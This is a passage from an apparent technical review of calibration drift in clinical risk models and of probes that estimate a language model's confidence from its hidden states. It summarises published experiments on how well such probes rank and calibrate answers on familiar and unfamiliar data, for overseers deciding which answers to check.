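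Moderate calibration can greatly affect how many patients are treated. Two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, ranked two million British patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A hospital that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore treat nearly twice as many men.

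Moderate calibration takes a lot of data to verify. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. A language model that is right 95% of the time makes about 200 errors in 4,000 answers. At ten random checks a day, finding them would take more than a year, and the company might well have replaced the model by then. With smaller samples, the paper calls it defensible to assess only the intercept and slope, though the example above shows what those two numbers can miss.

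### Alarms for drift

Many hospitals that update their models do so on a fixed schedule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reports that research has found fixed schedules inefficient and sometimes harmful. A yearly update may come eleven months after a sudden change, or replace a good model with one fitted to too little data.

Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, built an alarm that responds to outcomes as they arrive. It maintains a calibration curve $g$, which converts a predicted risk $p$ into the rate at which the event has actually been happening. Each new outcome $y$ moves the curve's coefficients $\beta$ a small step in the direction that would have predicted that outcome better:

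$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\beta\,\ell\big(y_t,\,g_{\beta_t}(p_t)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor prediction and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The distance between $p$ and $g(p)$ estimates the current miscalibration. The system keeps a window of these distances and compares the older part of the window with the newer part. If the newer distances are larger by more than chance would explain, the system raises an alarm and discards the older part.

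The system recommends that the hospital use the data in the remaining window for the update. In simulations, it detected drift accurately, and the windows it recommended consisted mostly of data from after the drift began. It also detected drift in case studies.

The first wave of COVID-19 in New York City was a hard test for this kind of monitoring, because treatment, survival and the mix of patients were all changing at once. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether patients would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system checked each model on the latest 2,000 patients and updated it if its miscalibration had passed a threshold. The updated models stayed calibrated through later waves and always outperformed their original versions, under all three fitting methods.

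An alarm can also prevent unnecessary updates. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were slightly worse calibrated than unchanged ones, because each update added noise. When the event rate changed, the unchanged model's intercept moved steadily away from zero, while every updating method tested kept the intercept closer to zero.

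Much current work still does not include monitoring. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) cites an earlier review that found studies of kidney injury models seldom reported calibration. The paper's own evidence suggests that local recalibration matters more than a complex design when a model moves to a new hospital. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) had an AUROC near 0.90 on external patients, which alone would have made it look ready for use. But it predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred, and its calibration slope was 0.304, so its predicted risks were far too extreme.

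### Choosing an update

When monitoring raises an alarm, the model's maintainers have to decide how much of it to change. The smallest update shifts only the intercept of the recalibration formula, rescaling also changes its slope, and refitting re-estimates every weight. *Learning from drops* (2026), a guide to cancer prediction from blood samples, recommends the smaller changes when the model still ranks patients well, and a more extensive revision when the relationship between the predictors and the outcome has changed.

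*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied all three to a model that predicts the chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). These are some of the model's coefficients, on the logit scale. ICSI is a form of IVF in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg.

| | Original | New intercept | Rescaled | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
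| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| ICSI instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The intercept hardly moved, so the original predictions were about right on average. Rescaling multiplied every other coefficient by about 0.74, because the predictions had been too extreme. Refitting removed the apparent advantage of ICSI and reversed the sign of the coefficient for male infertility. Adjusting the intercept or rescaling could not have made those changes, because both leave the ranking of couples unchanged.

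Correcting a model from the new event rate alone can make its calibration worse. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for predicting blocked heart arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it, so the base-rate formula would multiply every patient's odds by 1.75. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, and this correction would have increased the error. Finding the right correction required comparing the model's predictions with checked outcomes, and refitting the model on those outcomes improved its calibration.

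A closed test is a way to choose how much to update a risk model. It compares the refitted model with the original, then with a version that has a new intercept, and then with a rescaled version, stopping at the first simpler model that fits the new data about as well. This protects against refitting on too small a sample. Davis's group later developed a test with the same purpose that works for any kind of model, including those without an intercept.

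Simple recalibration is often enough. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared several strategies for updating models that predict deaths, varying the update interval and the amount of past data used. Frequent recalibration worked best and was least sensitive to those settings. This is compatible with the simulations in which updating did slight harm, because frequent recalibration does little harm when it estimates only one or two numbers and can help a great deal when the event rate is changing.

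An overseer who has checked 400 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time has about 20 errors to learn from. That is enough to estimate a new intercept roughly, but an estimate of the slope would be uncertain, and refitting thousands of probe weights would also require older data.

### When treatment changes the outcome

All of these updates assume that the recorded outcomes are what the model was meant to predict. This may no longer be true once clinicians act on the model's predictions. The veterans' study avoided the problem because its models were fitted to old records and had no influence on those patients' care.

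Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of an event if untreated. A model correctly predicts 30%, the hospital treats everyone above 20%, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 150 patients then have the event, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will predict 15% for similar patients, the hospital won't treat them, and 300 of the next 1,000 will have the event.

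Lenert and colleagues (2019) point out that the more effective a model and the treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade. The model can also become worse at ranking patients by risk, because treated high-risk patients start to have the same outcomes as untreated patients at lower risk. Refitting may not help, since the refitted model learns the same distorted relationship. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model, so that it estimates risk with and without treatment separately. This requires good records of which patients received which treatment, and the untreated risk is hard to estimate for patients whom clinicians nearly always treat.

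Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient goes without ECMO and dies. Developers then retrain the model on this death and others like it, which lowers the predicted survival of such patients further, and a calibration check would not detect the problem.

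### When overseers check only doubtful answers

Overseers should have an easier task than hospitals, because checking an answer doesn't change whether the model got it right. But they can still recreate the hospital's problem by keeping careless records. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to each of 400 code changes, and 240 are right. Reviewers read them all and repair the other 160 before release. If the company records only whether the released code worked, all 400 count as successes, and recalibration will raise their confidence from 0.6 to nearly 1. Reviewers will then release the next 400 unread, and repairing the 160 errors among them will take 533 hours at 200 minutes each, compared with 67 hours to check all 400. Overseers can avoid this by recording whether each answer was right before anyone corrected it.

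Missing labels are a harder problem. An overseer who checks only answers with confidence below 0.95 gets no labels for the rest. The probe might be calibrated below 0.95 while answers marked 0.97 are right only 88% of the time, perhaps because an update made the model confidently wrong about one subject. Recalibrating on the checked answers would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, leaving the 0.97 unchanged. A drift alarm wouldn't go off either, because it would receive no outcomes for the affected answers.

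Complaints will reveal some of the errors among the accepted answers, but not those that nobody notices, such as a wrong figure in a report. Nobody reports the answers that were right, so the overseer also has no total to compare the errors with.

Random checks of accepted answers solve this. If the overseer checks each accepted answer with probability $\pi$, whoever refits or recalibrates the probe can weight each checked answer by $1/\pi$. With $\pi=0.05$, each checked answer counts as 20. These checks only require the overseer to spend some time reading, whereas the equivalent experiment in medicine would withhold treatment from randomly chosen high-risk patients, which would usually be unethical.

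Checking a 5% sample of 10,000 accepted answers a year means 500 checks, or about 83 hours at ten minutes each. If 15 of the 500 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 4.9%, which is just low enough to support accepting answers at a 5% error limit. If an update then raised the error rate to 8%, three months of sampling would find about ten errors instead of the expected four. The overseer would probably notice by then, but would already have accepted about 2,400 answers unread at the higher error rate.

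## Experiments on familiar data: confidence read from activations

Most experiments on confidence probes fit the probe on some questions from a single collection and test it on the rest. The test questions are new, but they have the same topics, format and difficulty as the training questions, and the model and grader are also the same. These are the easiest conditions for a probe, so one that does badly here is hardly worth trying on unfamiliar work.

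### Building a probe

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used a fairly typical method. It starts with questions that have known answers, and Kale took samples of 1,800 from public collections on factual recall, logic and mathematics. Five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. Software graded the answers against the answer key. Kale then showed each model the question and its own answer, asked how likely the answer was to be right, and, before the model replied, stored the last token's hidden state at every eighth layer.

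Each answer now has a list of thousands of numbers and a right-or-wrong label. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them at random. Kale therefore compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most between examples. The probe itself is a logistic regression:

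$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the compressed hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. If $h$ were the two numbers 2 and 1, with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the sum would be 0.8 and the confidence 0.69. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest logarithmic score on the training answers, usually with a penalty on large weights.

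The last step is to test the probe on answers not used to fit it. Kale used 60% of the answers to fit the probe, including a tenth of these to choose the best layer, and tested it on the other 40%. Choosing the layer on the test answers would have made the probe look better than it was.

### What each choice changes

The probe learns a base rate of correct answers from the mix of questions it is trained on. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65%, which gives the probe enough examples of both. But a probe fitted on such a mix needs the base-rate correction wherever the model's usual accuracy differs from its accuracy on the mix.

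Probes do better if they read the hidden state after the model has answered rather than before. In Kale's experiments this raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76 for factual questions, from 0.63 to 0.72 for logic and from 0.63 to 0.67 for mathematics. It also took more than twice as much computation, because the model had to write the answer first. A compromise that takes less computation is to fit the early probe to the later probe's confidences instead of the right-or-wrong labels. This gave AUROCs of 0.73, 0.70 and 0.65 respectively, and once trained, the probe doesn't need the model to answer first.

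For a long answer, a developer can give the probe either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. Subramani and colleagues, whose EURO measure scores a probe by the decisions it supports, used the average. Averaging uses the whole answer but can dilute a local mistake. If two tokens in a 200-token answer give the wrong date, their hidden states make up only 1% of the average, though later tokens may also reflect the error.

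The middle layers of the model matter most for reading confidence from activations. Subramani and colleagues found that probes on multiple-choice questions performed about equally across the first 40% of layers, improved steadily up to about 65%, and then levelled off. Kale found that calibration was best around layers 16 to 24 and declined towards the output.

Errors in grading are harder to notice because they change which answers count as correct. Suppose a lenient grader passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. If it passes 95% of a group of answers, only 90% of the group is right. A probe that fits these labels perfectly will give the group a confidence of 0.95, and it will appear well calibrated on held-out answers graded the same way. An overseer who relies on that number will accept twice as many errors as intended. String comparison can make the opposite mistake, such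 as rejecting "JFK" when the answer key has "John F. Kennedy".

Many developers now use a language model to grade answers. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Kapoor and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy estimates differed from human ones by 4.5% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 8.7%. These gaps are about as large as the 5% error rate that an overseer with a 95% threshold will tolerate.

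### Two early experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The target was therefore the model's success rate on the question, whereas a probe fitted on one answer per question estimates whether that particular answer is correct.

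"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes adding a small output to a model that estimates, at the question's last token, the probability that the model will answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated estimates with an AUROC of 0.86. When it was also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming, its AUROC on new questions from the four tasks ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

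This was a forerunner of the confidence probe but not quite one itself, because Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model, so its hidden states could change to suit the task. They also point out that a model's success rate can differ from its knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number will be right about 75% of the time if it names random whole numbers up to 100.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to read a language model's hidden states and estimate whether a statement was true, leaving the model itself unchanged. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by taking facts from tables and making false versions with values from other rows. When tested on topics left out of its training data, the network averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b,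 using the best layer of each. OPT-6.7b did little better than guessing when it was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

Those statements came from tables, but an overseer needs to judge what the model writes. Azaria and Mitchell therefore tested the same classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, about half of them true. Its scores were still useful for ranking the sentences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 depending on the layer, but they were now too high, and it called about 70% of the sentences true. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was only 56% to 64%. Thresholds between 0.81 and 0.91, chosen on a sample of the sentences, raised this to 65% to 71%.

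### Three tasks and a misleading calibration score

Subramani and colleagues ran one of the broader tests of probes on a model's own answers. They tested six open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, writing calls to software tools, and summarising scientific abstracts in a sentence. Each probe was a random forest that used the hidden states of one layer and the token-probability confidence, though including the token-probability confidence made almost no difference.

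The main baselines recalibrated the probability of the model's whole output on the same training answers. Histogram recalibration replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin, while kernel recalibration uses a weighted average of the accuracy at nearby probabilities. In the table, "error" is a version of expected calibration error without fixed bins, and "utility" is EURO averaged over all thresholds (higher is better).

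| | Multiple choice: error | Utility | Tool use: error | Utility | Summaries: error | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Histogram recalibration | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Kernel recalibration | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Probe, early layer | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
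| Probe, middle layer | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Probe, late layer | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

In tool use, histogram recalibration had a utility of 0.78, no better than always stating the base rate. A developer who compared only calibration error would still choose it over the probes, because its error was 0.02 and theirs were 0.05 to 0.07. Always stating the base rate had an even lower error, 0.001. The probability of a whole tool call is evidently a poor indicator of whether the call is right, so recalibration gives nearly every call a confidence close to the average. The probes' confidences were slightly less well calibrated but differed far more between right and wrong calls.

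The probes' disadvantage in calibration could also have been due to chance, while their best gains in utility on multiple choice and tool use were statistically significant. Developers also don't have to give up calibration to gain utility. On a larger model with 30 billion parameters, a probe using ten compressed numbers from every layer had a calibration error of 0.025 and a utility of 0.865, compared with 0.028 and 0.820 for histogram recalibration.

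The probes needed few examples. For tool use with one of the models, most of the probes fitted on 25 answers outperformed both recalibration methods fitted on 1,000. An overseer who had to pay experts to mark answers could afford 25, but would need many more marked answers to check the probe.

Results were much worse on summarisation, which may be partly because of how correctness was defined. Subramani and colleagues counted a summary as correct if its word overlap with a reference summary reached 0.3. About 22% of the summaries met that threshold, whereas 60% would have met a threshold of 0.2 and only 6% a threshold of 0.4. A summary's usefulness doesn't change abruptly at 0.3, so a probe trained on this label may have little signal to learn. For decisions that demand high confidence, every method in the table scored 0.92, because so few summaries counted as correct that rejecting nearly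 all of them was almost always the right decision.

### Pushing on the final hidden state

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also use hidden states, but they measure how easily a small change would make the model choose a different word. For each token in an answer, they compute the direction $d$ in which the chosen token's probability falls fastest. They then move the final hidden state $H_0$ along it in five steps of increasing size:

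$$H_s=H_0+\epsilon_s d.$$

At each step, the method recomputes the probabilities of all possible tokens. This produces 75 measurements per token, such as how far the hidden state must move before another token becomes the most probable. A small neural network converts these measurements into a confidence score, on the idea that the hidden state should have to move further to change a more confident choice.

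The experiments covered four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions from collections not used in training. Compared with the strongest earlier method, the new method reduced expected calibration error by about 55% and the Brier score by about 21% on average. AUROC rose by about six percentage points.

Some of this improvement reflects weak baselines. On the standard multiple-choice questions, the largest model was right 82% of the time, so always stating 0.82 would give a Brier score of about 0.15. The better of the two leading earlier methods scored 0.159, worse than this constant, while the new method scored 0.108. With the smallest model, where that earlier method worked properly, the new method lowered the Brier score only from 0.181 to 0.171, and both methods had an AUROC of 0.771.

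The method helped even less on open-ended answers. Its Brier scores were between 0.20 and 0.23, only about 4% to 16% better than always stating each model's overall accuracy. The comparison also included ordinary hidden-state probes like those of Azaria and Mitchell, which ranked the smallest model's multiple-choice answers no better than chance. Since similar probes work in other experiments, this is weak evidence that the hidden states lacked the information. The probes may have been poorly suited to the training procedure or to the switch to a different collection of questions.

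### Linear probes and small neural networks

A more flexible probe can represent patterns that a weighted sum cannot, but it needs more examples. Kale compared logistic regression with neural networks of one and two hidden layers, training each on 600 answers per subject area. These are the average calibration errors after the model had answered.

| | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
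| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

The networks were so badly calibrated that they must have overfitted. A developer with a few hundred marked answers should therefore start with a linear probe. A nonlinear probe might still be able to extract more from hidden states, since better regularisation or more data might have improved the networks. Subramani and colleagues found random forests slightly better than logistic regression in early tests, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues' network was well calibrated on far fewer inputs.

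Even the logistic probes gave confidence levels that were off by 10 to 22 percentage points on average, on questions much like those in their training data. An overseer who accepts answers with confidence above 95% could not safely use the probes without recalibration.

### Whether internal access adds anything

A probe is useful only if it improves on what the overseer could learn from the model's output. Kale compared the best probes with the same models' stated confidence after answering. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.10 for factual recall, 0.07 for mathematics and 0.15 for logic, and their calibration error was lower by 0.06 to 0.18. Only the probes had learned from marked answers, so recalibrating the stated confidences might have removed much of the difference in calibration error. It could not have removed the difference in AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

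The stated confidence of these fairly small models is easy to beat. When Kale asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence after it had answered mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.79, while the probes on the open models averaged 0.67. These figures aren't directly comparable because they measure how well the success of different models was predicted, but a probe may add less when the model's own estimates are better.

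In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared probes against a stricter baseline, the model's output probabilities. They gave models sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

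Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions but was positive for invalid ones too, so the model always wrote "yes". Moving the threshold for answering "yes", which required fitting only one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

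| Model size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's gain in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.057–0.096 | 0.001–0.019 | 0.000–0.019 |

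The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's, mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". The margin avoided that problem too.

A gain of 0.01 in AUROC is small, but the score was already near its maximum. For the middle model, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by about half, from 2.1% to 1.1%. That model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe fitted on other kinds of proof was right in 63% of those cases. An overseer could use such disagreements between probe and answer to decide what to check.

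The probe's advantage was larger, at 0.118, when the smallest model had to follow two or three moves on a grid and confirm the final position. With four to six moves, both methods did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. So the probe helped most when the model could partly solve the problem.

These tasks are artificial, and output probabilities work best when the answer is one word. A tool call contains many tokens, some of them only punctuation or formatting, so multiplying all their probabilities gives a poor measure of whether the call is right. That may be why Subramani and colleagues found a large gain on tool calls and a smaller one on multiple choice. Using only the probabilities of the tokens that specify the tool and its inputs might shrink the gain on tool calls.

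If the results of Villuri and colleagues hold for larger models, restoring access to token probabilities would give customers of closed models most of the benefit for short answers, and they could recalibrate the probabilities themselves.

### Baselines for a fair test

Visible features of an answer can also explain a probe's success. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, did better than the hidden-state probes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognise from the text alone.

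Their first set of labels had hidden this. Those labels were based on keyword overlap, which counted 15.7% of conclusions as correct, while two language models judging by a strict standard accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's wording, so a probe could predict the labels from the wording alone and falsely appear to succeed, even on new kinds of proof.

A fair test therefore compares the probe with several baselines, all fitted on the same marked answers. The base rate for each kind of question shows whether the probe does more than recognise the subject. Recalibrated stated confidence and token probabilities show whether the probe adds information beyond the output, and agreement among repeated samples should be included when the budget allows. A classifier that sees only the text, including its length and signs of difficulty, can show whether the probe has merely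 learned what bad answers look like. Azaria and Mitchell included such a classifier, built on a separate language model. It reached only 54% accuracy on their statements, so wording alone did not explain their result.

### Limits of familiar questions

Even if the confidence scores passed all of these comparisons on familiar questions, an overseer would still have too little evidence about the answers with the highest scores. Kale's procedure leaves 720 test answers from a sample of 1,800. If 100 of them had confidence above 0.95 and three were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 1% to 8.5%, which is too wide to show whether the rate was below the required 5%.

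More test questions would solve that problem, but a random split would still give the probe the same mix of subjects in training and testing. Holding out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did, or whole kinds of proof, as Villuri and colleagues did, is a stricter check. A probe that can only tell history from chemistry, as in the earlier example, may appear to have skill on a random split but would show none within a held-out subject.

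## Experiments on unfamiliar data

Holding out a topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, changes what the questions are about but usually leaves their format, difficulty and grading unchanged. An overseer's work may differ from the training questions in all of these ways at once. Some researchers who tested probes under such changes reported that the probes transfer well, while others reported that they fail. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers from 2024 onwards and found that no two had used the same combination of unfamiliar question sets. Of these papers, 54% tested only one type of shift from the training data. The survey also found that 46% did not compare the probe with a strong baseline that needs no training, such as token-probability confidence, and 61% did not compare it with a strong simple probe.

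### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues built a common test, ProbeDrift, and used it to train and evaluate over 2,000 probes, mostly on the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the six test sets require answers of about two words on average to questions about science, trivia or a given passage. The other three require responses of about 37 words that either answer biomedical questions or summarize news articles. In the main comparison, they trained each probe on 1,800 answers and varied only where those answers came from.

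ProbeDrift scores a probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine an overseer who discards the least confident answer, then the next, and so on, each time noting the average correctness of those that remain. The area under that curve, $A$, is large if the wrong answers go first. The ratio compares it with the area for discarding at random and for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

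$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose a probe ranks four answers, from most to least confident, as right, wrong, right, wrong. As the overseer discards the least confident answers one by one, the share of right answers among those left goes from 50% to 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 0.667. With the oracle's ranking, the shares are 50%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 0.792. Random discarding averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore $0.167/0.292$, or about 0.57. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative PRR is worse.

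Like AUROC, PRR measures only ranking, so ProbeDrift can't show whether a probe stays calibrated.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's, applied to hidden states averaged over the answer. Token-probability confidence has the same score in every row because it needs no training data.

| Source of training answers | Short answers: middle-layer probe | Short: last-layer probe | Short: token probability | Long answers: middle-layer probe | Long: token probability |
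|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other collections, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other collection, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several collections, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One collection, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the best simple probe performed better than token-probability confidence on familiar questions but worse under every distribution shift. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe performed worse even on familiar questions, where it scored 0.58 against 0.64 for token probability, and its score fell to between 0.11 and 0.35 on unfamiliar ones.

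More elaborate probes were no more reliable on unfamiliar data. One applies a two-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, to token probabilities and to the weights that determine how much the model draws on earlier tokens. It matched the simple probe's 0.63 on familiar questions, but after training on one set of summaries it scored −0.36, which is worse than an overseer would do by choosing answers to check at random. Only one of the eleven trained methods beat token-probability confidence on short answers under any shift. It did so only on Llama under the mildest shift, by 0.59 to 0.57, and it also uses token probabilities.

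The middle-layer probe did worse after training on one collection of medical questions (0.26) than after training on three collections of summaries (0.35), although answering medical questions is nominally the same task as answering trivia. Variety in the training data may matter more than a nominally matching task. But the difference could also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the test five times, the score after training on a different task averaged 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the original run.

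More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. In a smaller version of the test, quadrupling the number of training answers raised the score from 0.36 to 0.40 under the mildest shift, and from 0.30 to 0.32 when the training answers came from a different task.

Linear probes fitted separately on each collection worked well on that collection, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. But the relationship between hidden states and correctness had changed. This looks like what the theory calls concept shift, though a probe can also fail because the new hidden states are unlike any in its training data.

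### When the grader changes the result

The near-chance scores on long answers are harder to interpret because most of them rely on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text is consistent with a reference answer. Stacey and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a grader. On the biomedical questions, a probe trained and tested with GPT-5's grades scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 under the mildest shift and 0.46 after training on a different task. A probe trained and tested with AlignScore scored 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19 in the same three conditions.

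That suggests probes can still work for long answers, but the result depends on the grader. The probe trained on GPT-5's grades scored −0.08 when AlignScore graded the same familiar test. The two graders evidently use different criteria. For example, AlignScore gave low scores to the model's bare yes-or-no answers.

A small human check doesn't settle which grader to trust. One of the researchers chose between pairs of outputs, and the team measured how well each grader agreed with those choices, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). On trivia, AlignScore scored 0.84 and GPT-5 scored 0.94. On news summaries, with 50 pairs, they scored 0.32 and 0.52. If graders agree this poorly with a person, a probe's low score may reflect bad labels as much as a bad probe. Switching only the test grader to GPT-5 raised the simple probe's scores on all three long-answer sets, but only to between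 0.08 and 0.14 under shift.

### Choices that familiar data hide

Developers usually choose a probe's design by its performance on familiar questions, but several choices that make almost no difference there matter on unfamiliar data. Averaged over both models and three test sets, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and a last-layer probe scored 0.52. After training on a different task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.25 and the last-layer probe scored −0.05. Middle layers had this advantage in nearly every model that Stacey and colleagues tried, although later layers worked better in one small Qwen model.

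The choice of tokens also has an effect that tests on familiar data can miss. A probe using the hidden state of the answer's last token scored 0.57 on familiar data, practically the same as one using the average over the whole answer. After training on a different task, the last-token probe scored only 0.09, lower than the 0.20 for a token picked at random from the answer. Including the prompt's tokens in the average lowered the score in both cases, to 0.33 on familiar data and 0.06 after training on a different task.

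Srey and colleagues tested transfer between seven question sets in three formats: short free answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. On familiar questions, a linear probe on averaged hidden states had a mean AUROC of 0.83 across five models. For Qwen-3-8B, one of those models, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on a different set in the same format and 0.64 in a different format. A probe that used the share of attention going to the prompt had an AUROC of 0.82 within a format but only 0.55 across formats. Developers who tested only on new trivia would have chosen the attention probe, which is the worse choice for an overseer who also needs to check yes-or-no answers.

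The most robust input for that model was a compressed one that combined the spread in the model's output probabilities with two measures of how much the hidden states vary between layers. Its AUROC was 0.76 within a format and 0.75 across formats. But the ranking of the inputs changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B, so a developer can't assume the same input will be best for another model. Some compressed measures are a single number, and developers have to fit them to data to learn whether a high value suggests a correct answer or a wrong one. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different question sets sometimes ranked the same answers in almost opposite orders.

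Srey and colleagues found that larger probes generally did worse than linear ones under transfer, while Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less robust. The fitting method explains most of this apparent disagreement. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers can stop it early. A closed-form solution computes the weights that best fit the training answers in a single calculation, so it easily overfits when there are thousands of weights.

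| Probe on middle-layer hidden states | Familiar data | Mildest shift | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, closed form, penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, closed form, compressed inputs | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These PRR figures come from Stacey and colleagues. Srey and colleagues used gradient descent with early stopping, so their linear probes correspond to those in the second row, which are about as robust as the neural network. A developer can use a linear probe, but should choose the fitting method carefully.

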